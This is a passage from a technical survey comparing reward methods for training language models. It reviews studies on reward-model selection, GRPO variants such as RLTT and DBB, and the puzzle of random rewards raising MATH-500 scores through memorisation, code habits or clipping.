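The gain is greatest when the model already succeeds fairly often but still has room to improve. The same reward can therefore produce very different gains on different subjects. In tests by Ni and colleagues, GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2% on MATH500 but only 5.2% on PharmDB, a clinical dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, improving by 1.4% on MATH500 and 16.7% on PharmDB.

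These models' pretraining data are not public, so the team also trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles, such as replacing each letter in a string according to a fixed rule. GRPO improved performance on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle only when the puzzle overlapped enough with what the model had already learned. This may help explain why some models improve even with random rewards.

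The theoretical limit is weak because language models give almost every possible answer some probability above zero, and with *β* = 0.001 the factor *a* is exp(1,000), large enough to make almost any rare answer nearly certain. In practice, training is limited because it can reward only the answers it samples. If one answer in a thousand is correct, a group of sixteen has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer.

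The formula also treats each question separately. In a real model, training on easier problems can make correct answers to harder ones more common, so a solution that was too rare to appear at the start may later appear often enough for GRPO to reward it.

Mittal and colleagues provide evidence against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making its already probable answers more probable. They used the same training system to reward either correct answers or answers to which the starting model assigned high probability. Rewarding correctness gave better and more stable results on three models, with the clearest advantage on difficult competition problems. On those problems, two sharpening methods that require no training did worse than ordinary sampling.

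That experiment shows that rewarding correct answers has different effects from rewarding merely probable ones. It doesn't test whether the trained models could solve problems that the starting models couldn't, since training with a correctness reward also has to start from answers the model can already produce. The apparently new strategies that Cheng and colleagues found after mathematics training are more direct evidence on that question, but they aren't conclusive.

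## Experiments that compare rewards on several benchmarks

Researchers can compare rewards by using each one to choose among answers that a language model has already written, or by training the language model with each reward and testing the result. Choosing takes much less compute, and it isolates the quality of the reward because the language model never changes. Training can reveal side effects on subjects far from the training data, but it also changes the length and presentation of the answers, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

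### Choosing among finished answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 13 reward models and a simple baseline choose correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to raise the predicted score.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP Plus (short programming tasks) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). Four language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, wrote 32 answers to each question. The team dropped most questions that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, since the answers to these give a reward model little to choose between. That left about 512 questions per benchmark.

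Their main test was best-of-K, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of K answers. A larger K gives it more correct answers to choose from, but also more wrong ones that it could score too highly. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the reward model scores at 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones, which it scores at 0.9 and 0.2. If K different answers are drawn at random, the reward model picks a correct one 50% of the time when K is 1 or 2, 25% when K is 3, and 0% when K is 4, because the wrong answer scored at 0.9 is then always included.

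A best-of-K result can therefore mean the highest point on this curve or its final value at K = 32. The appendix table with the scores for each benchmark doesn't specify which it shows, but it is probably the highest point. In that table, the baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably scores longer answers higher, averages 0.473. A second table separates the results by answering model, and there the baseline averages 0.494 at its highest points and only 0.390 at K = 32. The 0.473 average is too high for a final value, but it fits the peak of a curve averaged over the four answering models, because that peak can't be higher than the average of their separate peaks.

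This choice flatters reward models that wrong answers fool at large K. The table below shows some of the scores in percent.

| Reward model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 76.1 | 60.7 | 49.9 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.7 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 67.3 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 65.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 63.8 | 55.2 | 45.7 | 56.2 |
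| Eurus-RM-7B | 60.7 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.0 | 48.1 | 45.0 | 81.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 53.8 | 41.1 | 45.1 | 57.2 |

InternLM2-20B scores 3.5 points higher than the 7B version on MMLU-Pro but 1.4 points lower on MATH. Two other measures in the paper show the same reversal, but they use the same questions and answers, so they add little independent evidence. With 512 questions, two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 6 points to exceed the 95% margin. A paired comparison would have a narrower margin, but a 1.4-point difference is only about seven questions.

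Nemotron and InternLM2-7B provide stronger evidence of a reversal. Nemotron leads by 5.9 points on MMLU-Pro and trails by 5.3 on MATH, and both differences are close to the unpaired margin. The clearest reversal is between OffsetBias and Athene-RM-70B. OffsetBias scores 7.1 points higher on MBPP Plus, a programming benchmark, and 17.1 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Both differences exceed their margins, although some questions may appear more than once with answers from different models, which would widen the margins somewhat.

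Of the 91 pairs of reward models, 11 rank in opposite orders on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Among these 11, Eurus and InternLM2-1.8B have the widest gap on MMLU-Pro, where Eurus scores 6.9 points higher, but Eurus scores 1.3 points lower on GPQA. The GPQA difference is at most 1.8 points in all 11 pairs, so none is a convincing reversal.

GPQA separated these reward models poorly, with scores spanning 8 points compared with 27 on MMLU-Pro. When choosing between one correct and one wrong answer, Athene-RM-70B was right 77% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 59% on GPQA, where random guessing would get 50%. If a reward model can barely recognise correct answers to graduate science questions, its rank among models with similar scores will often change by chance.

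Frick and colleagues also used nine of the reward models in training. They used each one to pick a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, then compared the trained models.

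The model trained with the InternLM2-7B reward model was rated 1204, and the one trained with InternLM2-20B was rated 1173, slightly below the untrained model's 1178. The 95% ranges of the two trained models don't overlap. However, the 20B reward model had the higher best-of-K average, at 59.8% against 57.3%. The ratings measure popularity with visitors, which isn't the same as accuracy, but the result is a reason not to assume that the reward model that is better at choosing answers will also train the better model.

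### Process and outcome rewards

A process reward should help most where the intermediate steps resemble those the reward model has learned to judge. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested how far that help extends. (This is a separate study from the 2026 comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning by Hou, Zhang and colleagues.)

To label the steps of mathematical solutions automatically, a language model continued each solution several times from a given step. The step's label was the share of continuations that reached the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step and only one of eight after the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake. For programming and general conversation, the process reward model learned only from judgements of whole answers, like the outcome reward model.

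The two kinds of reward model then each chose among 64 answers from GLM4-9B-chat. The process reward model did better than the outcome reward model on MATH-500 at every size tested. On GPQA, the 9-billion-parameter process reward model did worse and the 32-billion-parameter one did better. These results were reversed on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The paper shows these results only in charts without error bars, so the size of each reversal is uncertain. The weak GPQA result at 9B appeared again when Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, so it doesn't depend on one model's style. The team concluded that process rewards don't generalise well beyond the subject of their step labels, and used only outcome rewards in its training experiments.

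These two studies are now mostly of historical interest because their language models date from 2024 and didn't write the long chains of thought that later training produces. Ai and colleagues more recently compared outcome and process rewards in training instead of selection, but the differences they found on GPQA Diamond are too small to settle the question.

### A larger reward model in training

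Hou and colleagues also trained GLM4-9B with GRPO and PPO, using outcome reward models of 9B and 32B. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older algorithm that trains an additional model to predict the expected reward. The reward models were trained on about 40% general conversation, 30% mathematics and 30% code. The table gives accuracy in percent. Before this training, GLM4-9B scored 27.8% on GPQA and 71.4% on MMLU.

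| Algorithm and answers per prompt | GPQA, 9B reward model | GPQA, 32B reward model | MMLU, 9B reward model | MMLU, 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 answers | 30.1 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| PPO, 16 answers | 31.5 | 33.0 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| GRPO, 4 answers | 31.1 | 32.3 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 31.7 | 33.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |

The larger reward model raised the GPQA score in all four comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. It lowered the MMLU score in three of them and raised it in the fourth. With PPO and 16 answers, it appears to help on GPQA, where the score rose 1.5 points, and hurt on MMLU, where the score fell 1.7. A 1.7-point drop would exceed sampling error on the full MMLU test, but a 1.5-point gain on GPQA wouldn't, even on the main set of 448 questions. The one MMLU increase, with GRPO and four answers, was also 1.7 points.

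The team suggests that the larger reward model lowers MMLU scores more as the number of answers per prompt grows. The table gives this some support, since moving from 4 to 16 answers lowered the MMLU score under both algorithms with the 32B reward model, but never with the 9B one. Repeated training runs would show whether the pattern is more than chance.

The larger reward model's downside was clearer on AlignBench, which tests how well a model responds to ordinary Chinese-language requests, and where the smaller reward model had a definite advantage. The larger one did better on mathematics, code and GPQA. The paper's explanation is that the larger model fitted the noise in human preferences more closely. If so, it was better at assessing correctness but worse at predicting what people like, so no single score could describe its quality.

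### Training every pass of a looped model

All the methods compared in the two most recent training studies use the same basic reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The studies call this a comparison of rewards, but the methods differ in how they use that number to update the model.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) studies looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times, instead of once, before writing the next token. A looped model could make a prediction after each pass. GRPO trains only the last of these predictions, while the paper's method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), trains all of them.

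For a token in an answer with advantage *A*, GRPO works on the quantity

*A* log *P*₄,

where *P*₄ is the probability of that token after the fourth and last pass. RLTT replaces it with

*A* (*w*₁ log *P*₁ + *w*₂ log *P*₂ + *w*₃ log *P*₃ + *w*₄ log *P*₄),

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose a token in a correct answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 after the four passes. The direct push on the token's score after a given pass is *A* times the weight times (1 − *P*). GRPO gives the last pass a push of 0.2*A* and the others none. RLTT with equal weights gives the four passes 0.20*A*, 0.15*A*, 0.10*A* and 0.05*A*, so most of the pressure falls on reaching the right token early.

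The experiment used two looped models, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both methods used the same MATH problems for 140 training steps, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The main results use weights from the model's estimate of when to stop looping.

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | MMLU-STEM | 78.4 | 81.1 | 83.8 |
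| Ouro-1.4B | GPQA | 12.1 | 14.7 | 26.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B | MMLU-STEM | 84.4 | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | GPQA | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |

RLTT beat GRPO on both tests at both sizes. The GPQA percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198, the size of Diamond, so the lead of 18.7 points at 2.6B is 37 questions. Williams and Tureci repeated the tests with ten random seeds for sampling answers and got very similar results. On GPQA at 1.4B, for example, GRPO scored 13.4% and RLTT 26.9%, with standard deviations of less than 2 points. The models were not retrained for each seed, so the repeats don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

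The token limit probably explains much of the GPQA gain. After GRPO, the larger model scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that finishes its answers should rarely do that badly, so many of its answers were probably cut off or unreadable. If both trained versions were right on half of the GPQA answers they finished, the entire difference would come from finishing more answers, with the GRPO version finishing 39% and the RLTT version 77%.

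Training with RLTT made the answers shorter, although nothing in the reward favours short answers. Williams and Tureci attribute the GPQA result to efficiency, saying that GRPO often uses tokens on unproductive exploration. This efficiency is an advantage for users who have to limit answer length, but it is a confounding factor for researchers who want to know whether mathematics training improved a model's science.

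They varied the limit on MATH-500, which gives some idea of how large the effect is. The scores are for the 2.6B model.

| Token limit | Before training | GRPO | RLTT | RLTT's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 78.4 | 36.0 |
| 2,048 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 86.0 | 14.4 |
| 3,072 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 8.4 |
| 4,096 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 9.0 |

On MATH-500, RLTT's lead shrinks by more than a third when both methods get 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, and then seems to level off. A similar reduction on GPQA would leave RLTT about 12 points ahead, but the reduction could differ there because the model never trained on GPQA and may need longer answers. The MMLU-STEM scores are far above chance, so missing answers are a smaller problem on that benchmark, though they may still account for part of the 3.5-point lead.

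Unequal token limits also explain a possible reversal within mathematics. The 1.4B model scored 90.8% on GSM8K after RLTT and 92.4% after GRPO, averaged over ten seeds. The difference is statistically significant, but the model could write 3,072 tokens with GRPO and only 512 with RLTT.

On the 2.6B model, the best choice of weights also depended on the benchmark. With equal weights, RLTT scored 45.5% on GPQA and 59.1% on MBPP, a programming test. With the weights from the main experiment, it scored 38.4% and 64.6%. GRPO scored 61.3% on MBPP, which is higher than RLTT with equal weights. The paper describes the differences between weightings as modest, and they are modest compared with RLTT's lead over GRPO on GPQA. But a researcher who tested only GPQA would choose the weighting that was worst at programming.

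### A steadier estimate of the average reward

With only a few answers per problem, the average reward that GRPO uses for comparison is a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds. If the true success rate is 25%, an average over eight answers is typically off by about 15 percentage points.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reduce this error by remembering earlier results on the same problem. Their method, DBB, keeps two running totals, *α* for correct answers and *β* for wrong ones, and both start at 1. Each time the problem comes up, with *S* of *N* answers correct, the totals become

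*α* = *λα*₀ + *S* and *β* = *λβ*₀ + *N* − *S*,

where *α*₀ and *β*₀ are the previous totals and *λ* sets how quickly old results fade. The estimated success rate is *α* / (*α* + *β*).

If *λ* = 0.5 and two of eight answers are correct the first time, *α* is 2.5 and *β* is 6.5, so the estimate is 28%. If all eight are wrong the second time, GRPO's average is zero, and so is every advantage. Under DBB, *α* is then 1.25 and *β* is 11.25, so the estimate is 10% and the estimated standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of (0 − 0.1) / 0.3, about −0.33, so the model learns to avoid those answers.

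Old results also bias the estimate, because the model has changed since then. To test whether using them is still worthwhile, Kim and colleagues drew 128 additional answers to some of the training problems and used them as a close approximation of the true success rate. DBB's estimate was closer to this rate than the simple average was for most values of *λ*, but not for values near 1, which give old results too much weight.

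The experiments compared DBB with four other methods for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,280 mathematics problems. RePO reuses old answers in full. GRESO tends to skip problems that are likely to give every answer the same reward, and DAPO replaces such problems with new ones. All five methods generated the same total number of answers. The table shows accuracy on the three far out-of-distribution benchmarks.

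| Model | Method | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 33.6 | 21.9 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePO | 36.6 | 25.3 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRESO | 35.7 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 33.7 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DBB | 40.8 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 50.2 | 45.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | RePO | 53.3 | 46.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRESO | 62.8 | 48.5 | 65.2 |
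| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 59.3 | 45.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | DBB | 63.1 | About 49.4 | 67.1 |

(The last GPQA figure is calculated from DBB's average over the three tests.)

DBB has the highest score in five of the six columns of results. The exception is BBH on the smaller model, where RePO leads by 0.7 points. The paper treats both this difference and DBB's lead over GRESO on GPQA with the larger model as ties. If the ranking of these methods often differed between MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, DBB would be very unlikely to do so well on all three.

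The comparison between RePO and GRPO is the exception. On the 8B model, RePO scores 3.1 points higher than GRPO on MMLU-Pro but 16.7 points lower on BBH. Both tests have thousands of questions, and both gaps are well beyond sampling error. On the 1.7B model, the BBH result reverses, with RePO scoring 17.7 points higher than GRPO.

RePO's win on one test and loss on the other are less certain to recur after a second training run. Each score comes from four runs that used different seeds to generate answers from the same trained model. If RePO and GRPO varied between training runs on MMLU-Pro and BBH as much as the exact ratio method of Yu and colleagues did on MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge, the 95% margins for a difference between single training runs would be about 6 points on MMLU-Pro and 16 on BBH. Only the BBH gap would exceed its margin, and only just. If they varied as little as the version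 without correction, both gaps would exceed their margins.

Answer format could also affect these scores. With the smaller model, GRPO scores 12.7% on BBH, well below chance, so many of its answers must have been missing, unreadable or systematically wrong. DBB's 17-point lead over GRPO on that test is therefore partly due to giving usable answers more often. RePO's low BBH score on the 8B model could have a similar cause. Counting the unreadable answers would help to settle this.

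Another weakness of the comparison is that DBB used a much wider clipping range than the other methods, which let a single update move a token's probability further. Kim and colleagues gave GRPO the same wide range on the 1.7B model and found no improvement, which supports their claim that the estimate causes the gain. But they ran this check on mathematics problems, so it doesn't directly explain the larger gains on far out-of-distribution benchmarks.

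Results on the three distant tests differ more clearly from the mathematics results than from each other. On the 8B model, GRPO averaged 49.0% over six mathematics tests and GRESO averaged 46.9%, but GRESO led by 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro and by 6.0 points on BBH.

### The rewards side by side

The table lists the main training comparisons and two of the selection results. Each number is the first method's score minus the second's, in percentage points. A dash means the study didn't use the benchmark.

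| Study | Comparison | MMLU or variant | BBH | GPQA | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | InternLM2-20B against 7B, selection only | +3.5 | – | +1.4 | None |
| Frick and colleagues | Eurus-7B against InternLM2-1.8B, selection only | +6.9 | – | −1.3 | GPQA difference within error |
| Hou and colleagues | 32B against 9B reward model, PPO, 16 answers | −1.7 | – | +1.5 | GPQA difference within error |
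| Hou and colleagues | 32B against 9B reward model, GRPO, 4 answers | +1.7 | – | +1.2 | None |
| Williams and Tureci | RLTT against GRPO, 1.4B | +2.7 | – | +12.1 | None |
| Williams and Tureci | RLTT against GRPO, 2.6B | +3.5 | – | +18.7 | None |
| Kim and colleagues | DBB against GRPO, 1.7B | +7.2 | +17.0 | +6.0 | None |
| Kim and colleagues | DBB against GRPO, 8B | +13.0 | +7.9 | About +4.2 | None |
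| Kim and colleagues | RePO against GRPO, 1.7B | +3.0 | +17.7 | +3.4 | None |
| Kim and colleagues | RePO against GRPO, 8B | +3.1 | −16.7 | +1.1 | Beyond sampling error, but from one training run each |
| Kim and colleagues | DAPO against GRPO, 8B | +9.1 | +4.2 | −0.2 | GPQA difference within error |

The only reversal larger than sampling error is between RePO and GRPO on the 8B model, and it involves MMLU-Pro and BBH. None of the reversals involving GPQA exceeds sampling error, partly because GPQA is so small. A reward could lower a model's GPQA score by 3 points while raising its MMLU score, and most of these experiments would not detect the drop.

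### How the choice of benchmarks limits the evidence

The reversal between RePO and GRPO is visible only because Kim and colleagues included BBH. With MMLU-Pro and GPQA alone, RePO would have looked slightly better than GRPO at both sizes. The other three studies in the table left out BBH, and none of the four used AGIEval, so any similar reversals on those benchmarks would have gone unnoticed.

The chosen tests also tend to favour the same kind of answer. Williams and Tureci used the scientific and mathematical subjects of MMLU, school science questions, GPQA and programming. Working through a problem in steps helps on many of these questions, which makes the results more likely to agree. If a reward can raise one score and lower another by changing how often a model reasons instead of recalling, the most informative test to compare with GPQA would be one of plain recall, such as MMLU's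 history questions.

Developers of a new method also have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Kim and colleagues chose *λ* separately for each model size using scores on the mathematics tests they report, and took the rival methods' settings from earlier papers. They didn't use MMLU-Pro, GPQA or BBH to choose *λ*, so the scores on those tests are free of that bias. But a rival's published settings may suit a different model, and a badly tuned rival can fall behind on every benchmark even if it would lead on some of them with better settings.

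Other comparisons test an even narrower range of tasks. The study of human-inspired reward shaping used only BBH and a programming test for distant tasks, so it can't show whether a reward that preserves BBH scores lowers scores on MMLU or GPQA. Mittal and colleagues' results for likelihood-based rewards concern mathematics. A reward that favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability might do less harm on a test of recall, where the most probable answer is often right, but mathematics scores can't confirm this.

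## Random rewards: a gain that depended on the model and the benchmark

In 2025, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something else, and later studies disagree about what.

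### Five rewards and ten models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. They changed only the rule that decided whether an answer received a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
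| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points. That is more than the 95% margin for sampling error (about 5.4 points), but this margin doesn't cover variation between training runs.

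The team repeated the experiment on another specialised Qwen model and eight general ones. The two general Qwen models improved with every reward except the random one, including the one for wrong answers. The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only with correct rewards and changed little with random, format and incorrect ones. The four Llama models, from Meta, mostly gained little from these uninformative rewards or got worse.

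The gain also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of all ten models, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so 10.2 points is about three problems and 4.5 is just over one. The contrast between the two years is therefore suggestive but weak.

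### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that understated the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a prompt of irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online critique that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

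The model also had a useful habit that it could use more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right on 60.9% of the questions it answered this way and 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, code appeared in as many as 95.6% of its answers. If neither accuracy had changed, this shift alone would have raised the score to

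0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%,

which is about 10 of the 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer by saying that it would use Python. Its score rose to 64.4%, while the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Training with random rewards could therefore help Qwen by making its existing habit of writing code more common, and do nothing for a model without that habit. But code can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained as much on MATH-500 when incorrect answers earned a reward only if they contained no Python.

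### Completing problems from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They tested this as follows:

1. Cut off each problem after 60% of its text.
2. Give the model only the beginning, without its usual chat format.
3. Let it continue, always taking the most probable next token.
4. Count how often the continuation exactly matches the missing text.
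5. Check whether the continuation also contains the answer to the full problem.

One problem is to count the whole numbers *n* above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* can be any divisor of 24 except 1. In a test that kept only the first 40% of the text, the prompt ended before 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

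The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60 | 3.80 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many of the problems. If Qwen were just good at guessing how a mathematics problem continues, it should have completed some of the newer problems too.

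The test doesn't show that random rewards work by making the model recall memorised answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on common benchmark problems even when the numbers were changed and remembering the original answer would not help.

### New arithmetic problems

To test rewards on problems that Qwen could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. They called the resulting benchmark RandomCalculation. One expression is

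45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.000365.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero. The researchers instead gave an answer *a* to a problem with the correct value *b* a reward of

*r* = 1 − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *ε*), 1),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 earns about 0.9998, and an answer that is off by 0.4 earns about 0.8.

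The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step calculations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. When they inverted the reward, performance collapsed.

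Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, caused the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because RandomCalculation is a different kind of test as well as a new one. It requires long decimal calculations, and a habit that helps with a word problem may not help there.

### The clipping explanation

A random reward should have no consistent effect under GRPO, because every answer is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty rewards, give a more general rule. The average learning signal is proportional to

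*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers refused).

For a coin toss, *J* = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so there is no average direction.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping upsets this balance. GRPO typically sets limits 20% above and below a token's old probability. Beyond a limit, clipping removes updates that would push the probability further out but keeps those that would bring it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so its probability can be corrected in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can fall below 0.68 and be pushed back up, but it can't exceed 1, so it never gets the matching push down. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely should become even more likely.

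In their experiments, random rewards raised scores by about 21 points with clipping and gave no reliable gain without it, although some unclipped runs also reached high scores. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than their training runs, because the random signal largely cancels out over hundreds of updates, while a small correction in a constant direction adds up. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. With so much variation between runs, chance could explain part of the disagreement.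 Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in the February 2026 version of their paper, and caution there that gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in ability.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose *n* of *G* answers to a problem are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a proper reward gives the correct answers a combined advantage of

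*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*.

With twelve correct answers out of sixteen, that is 3. The paper shows that a random reward loses exactly this amount on average, and argues that strong models lose less. But losing the whole amount leaves correct answers with an average advantage of zero, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula also gives the same loss for four correct answers as for twelve. It can explain why training fluctuates most when about half the answers are correct, but it doesn't explain why a strong model would improve.

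Chen and colleagues' experiments support the idea better. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training, before the training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no comparable gain. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen, but these results don't rule out memorisation, because they acknowledge signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model and the stronger model.

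### Memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They studied questions that the model got wrong before training with uninformative rewards and right afterwards. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench.

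In a more selective test, a detector estimated from the model's internal activity whether the model was about to use a memorised answer. When it flagged a question, the researchers weakened 50 neurons in layer 19. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

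The researchers changed the model and observed the effect, so they can show that some of the new correct answers depend on these layers. They can't be sure that the layers retrieve memories, because they treated every newly solved question as leaked, and a model can also start solving a question because it presents its answer better. The MinervaMath results add to this doubt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the benchmark's 272 problems in Wu and colleagues' test, yet restoring the layers lowered its MinervaMath score too. Yan and colleagues limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family.

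### Gains on problems that could not have leaked

The strongest evidence that memorisation was not the only cause came in September 2026. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo2-7B saved at different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems.

At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this score by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next version, which had trained briefly on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text, started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average, with most of the gain coming from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across later versions, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

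The researchers then trained both versions on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. On answers written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version gained 0.6. Both versions trained on the same number of correct answers, so that number can't explain the differences between them.

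In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. The model had no real problems to practise on in either case, so it may have become better only at responding to the instruction. They accept that the cause could be this superficial. The average across runs is a fairer measure than the best run, because picking the best run requires an answer key, which the training was supposed to do without.

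These results show that random rewards can raise a score without leaked problems, but leaks may still have contributed to Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Random updates may bring out whatever a model already has but seldom uses, whether that is a memorised answer, a habit such as writing code, or a better way of presenting its answers.

### What carries over to distant benchmarks

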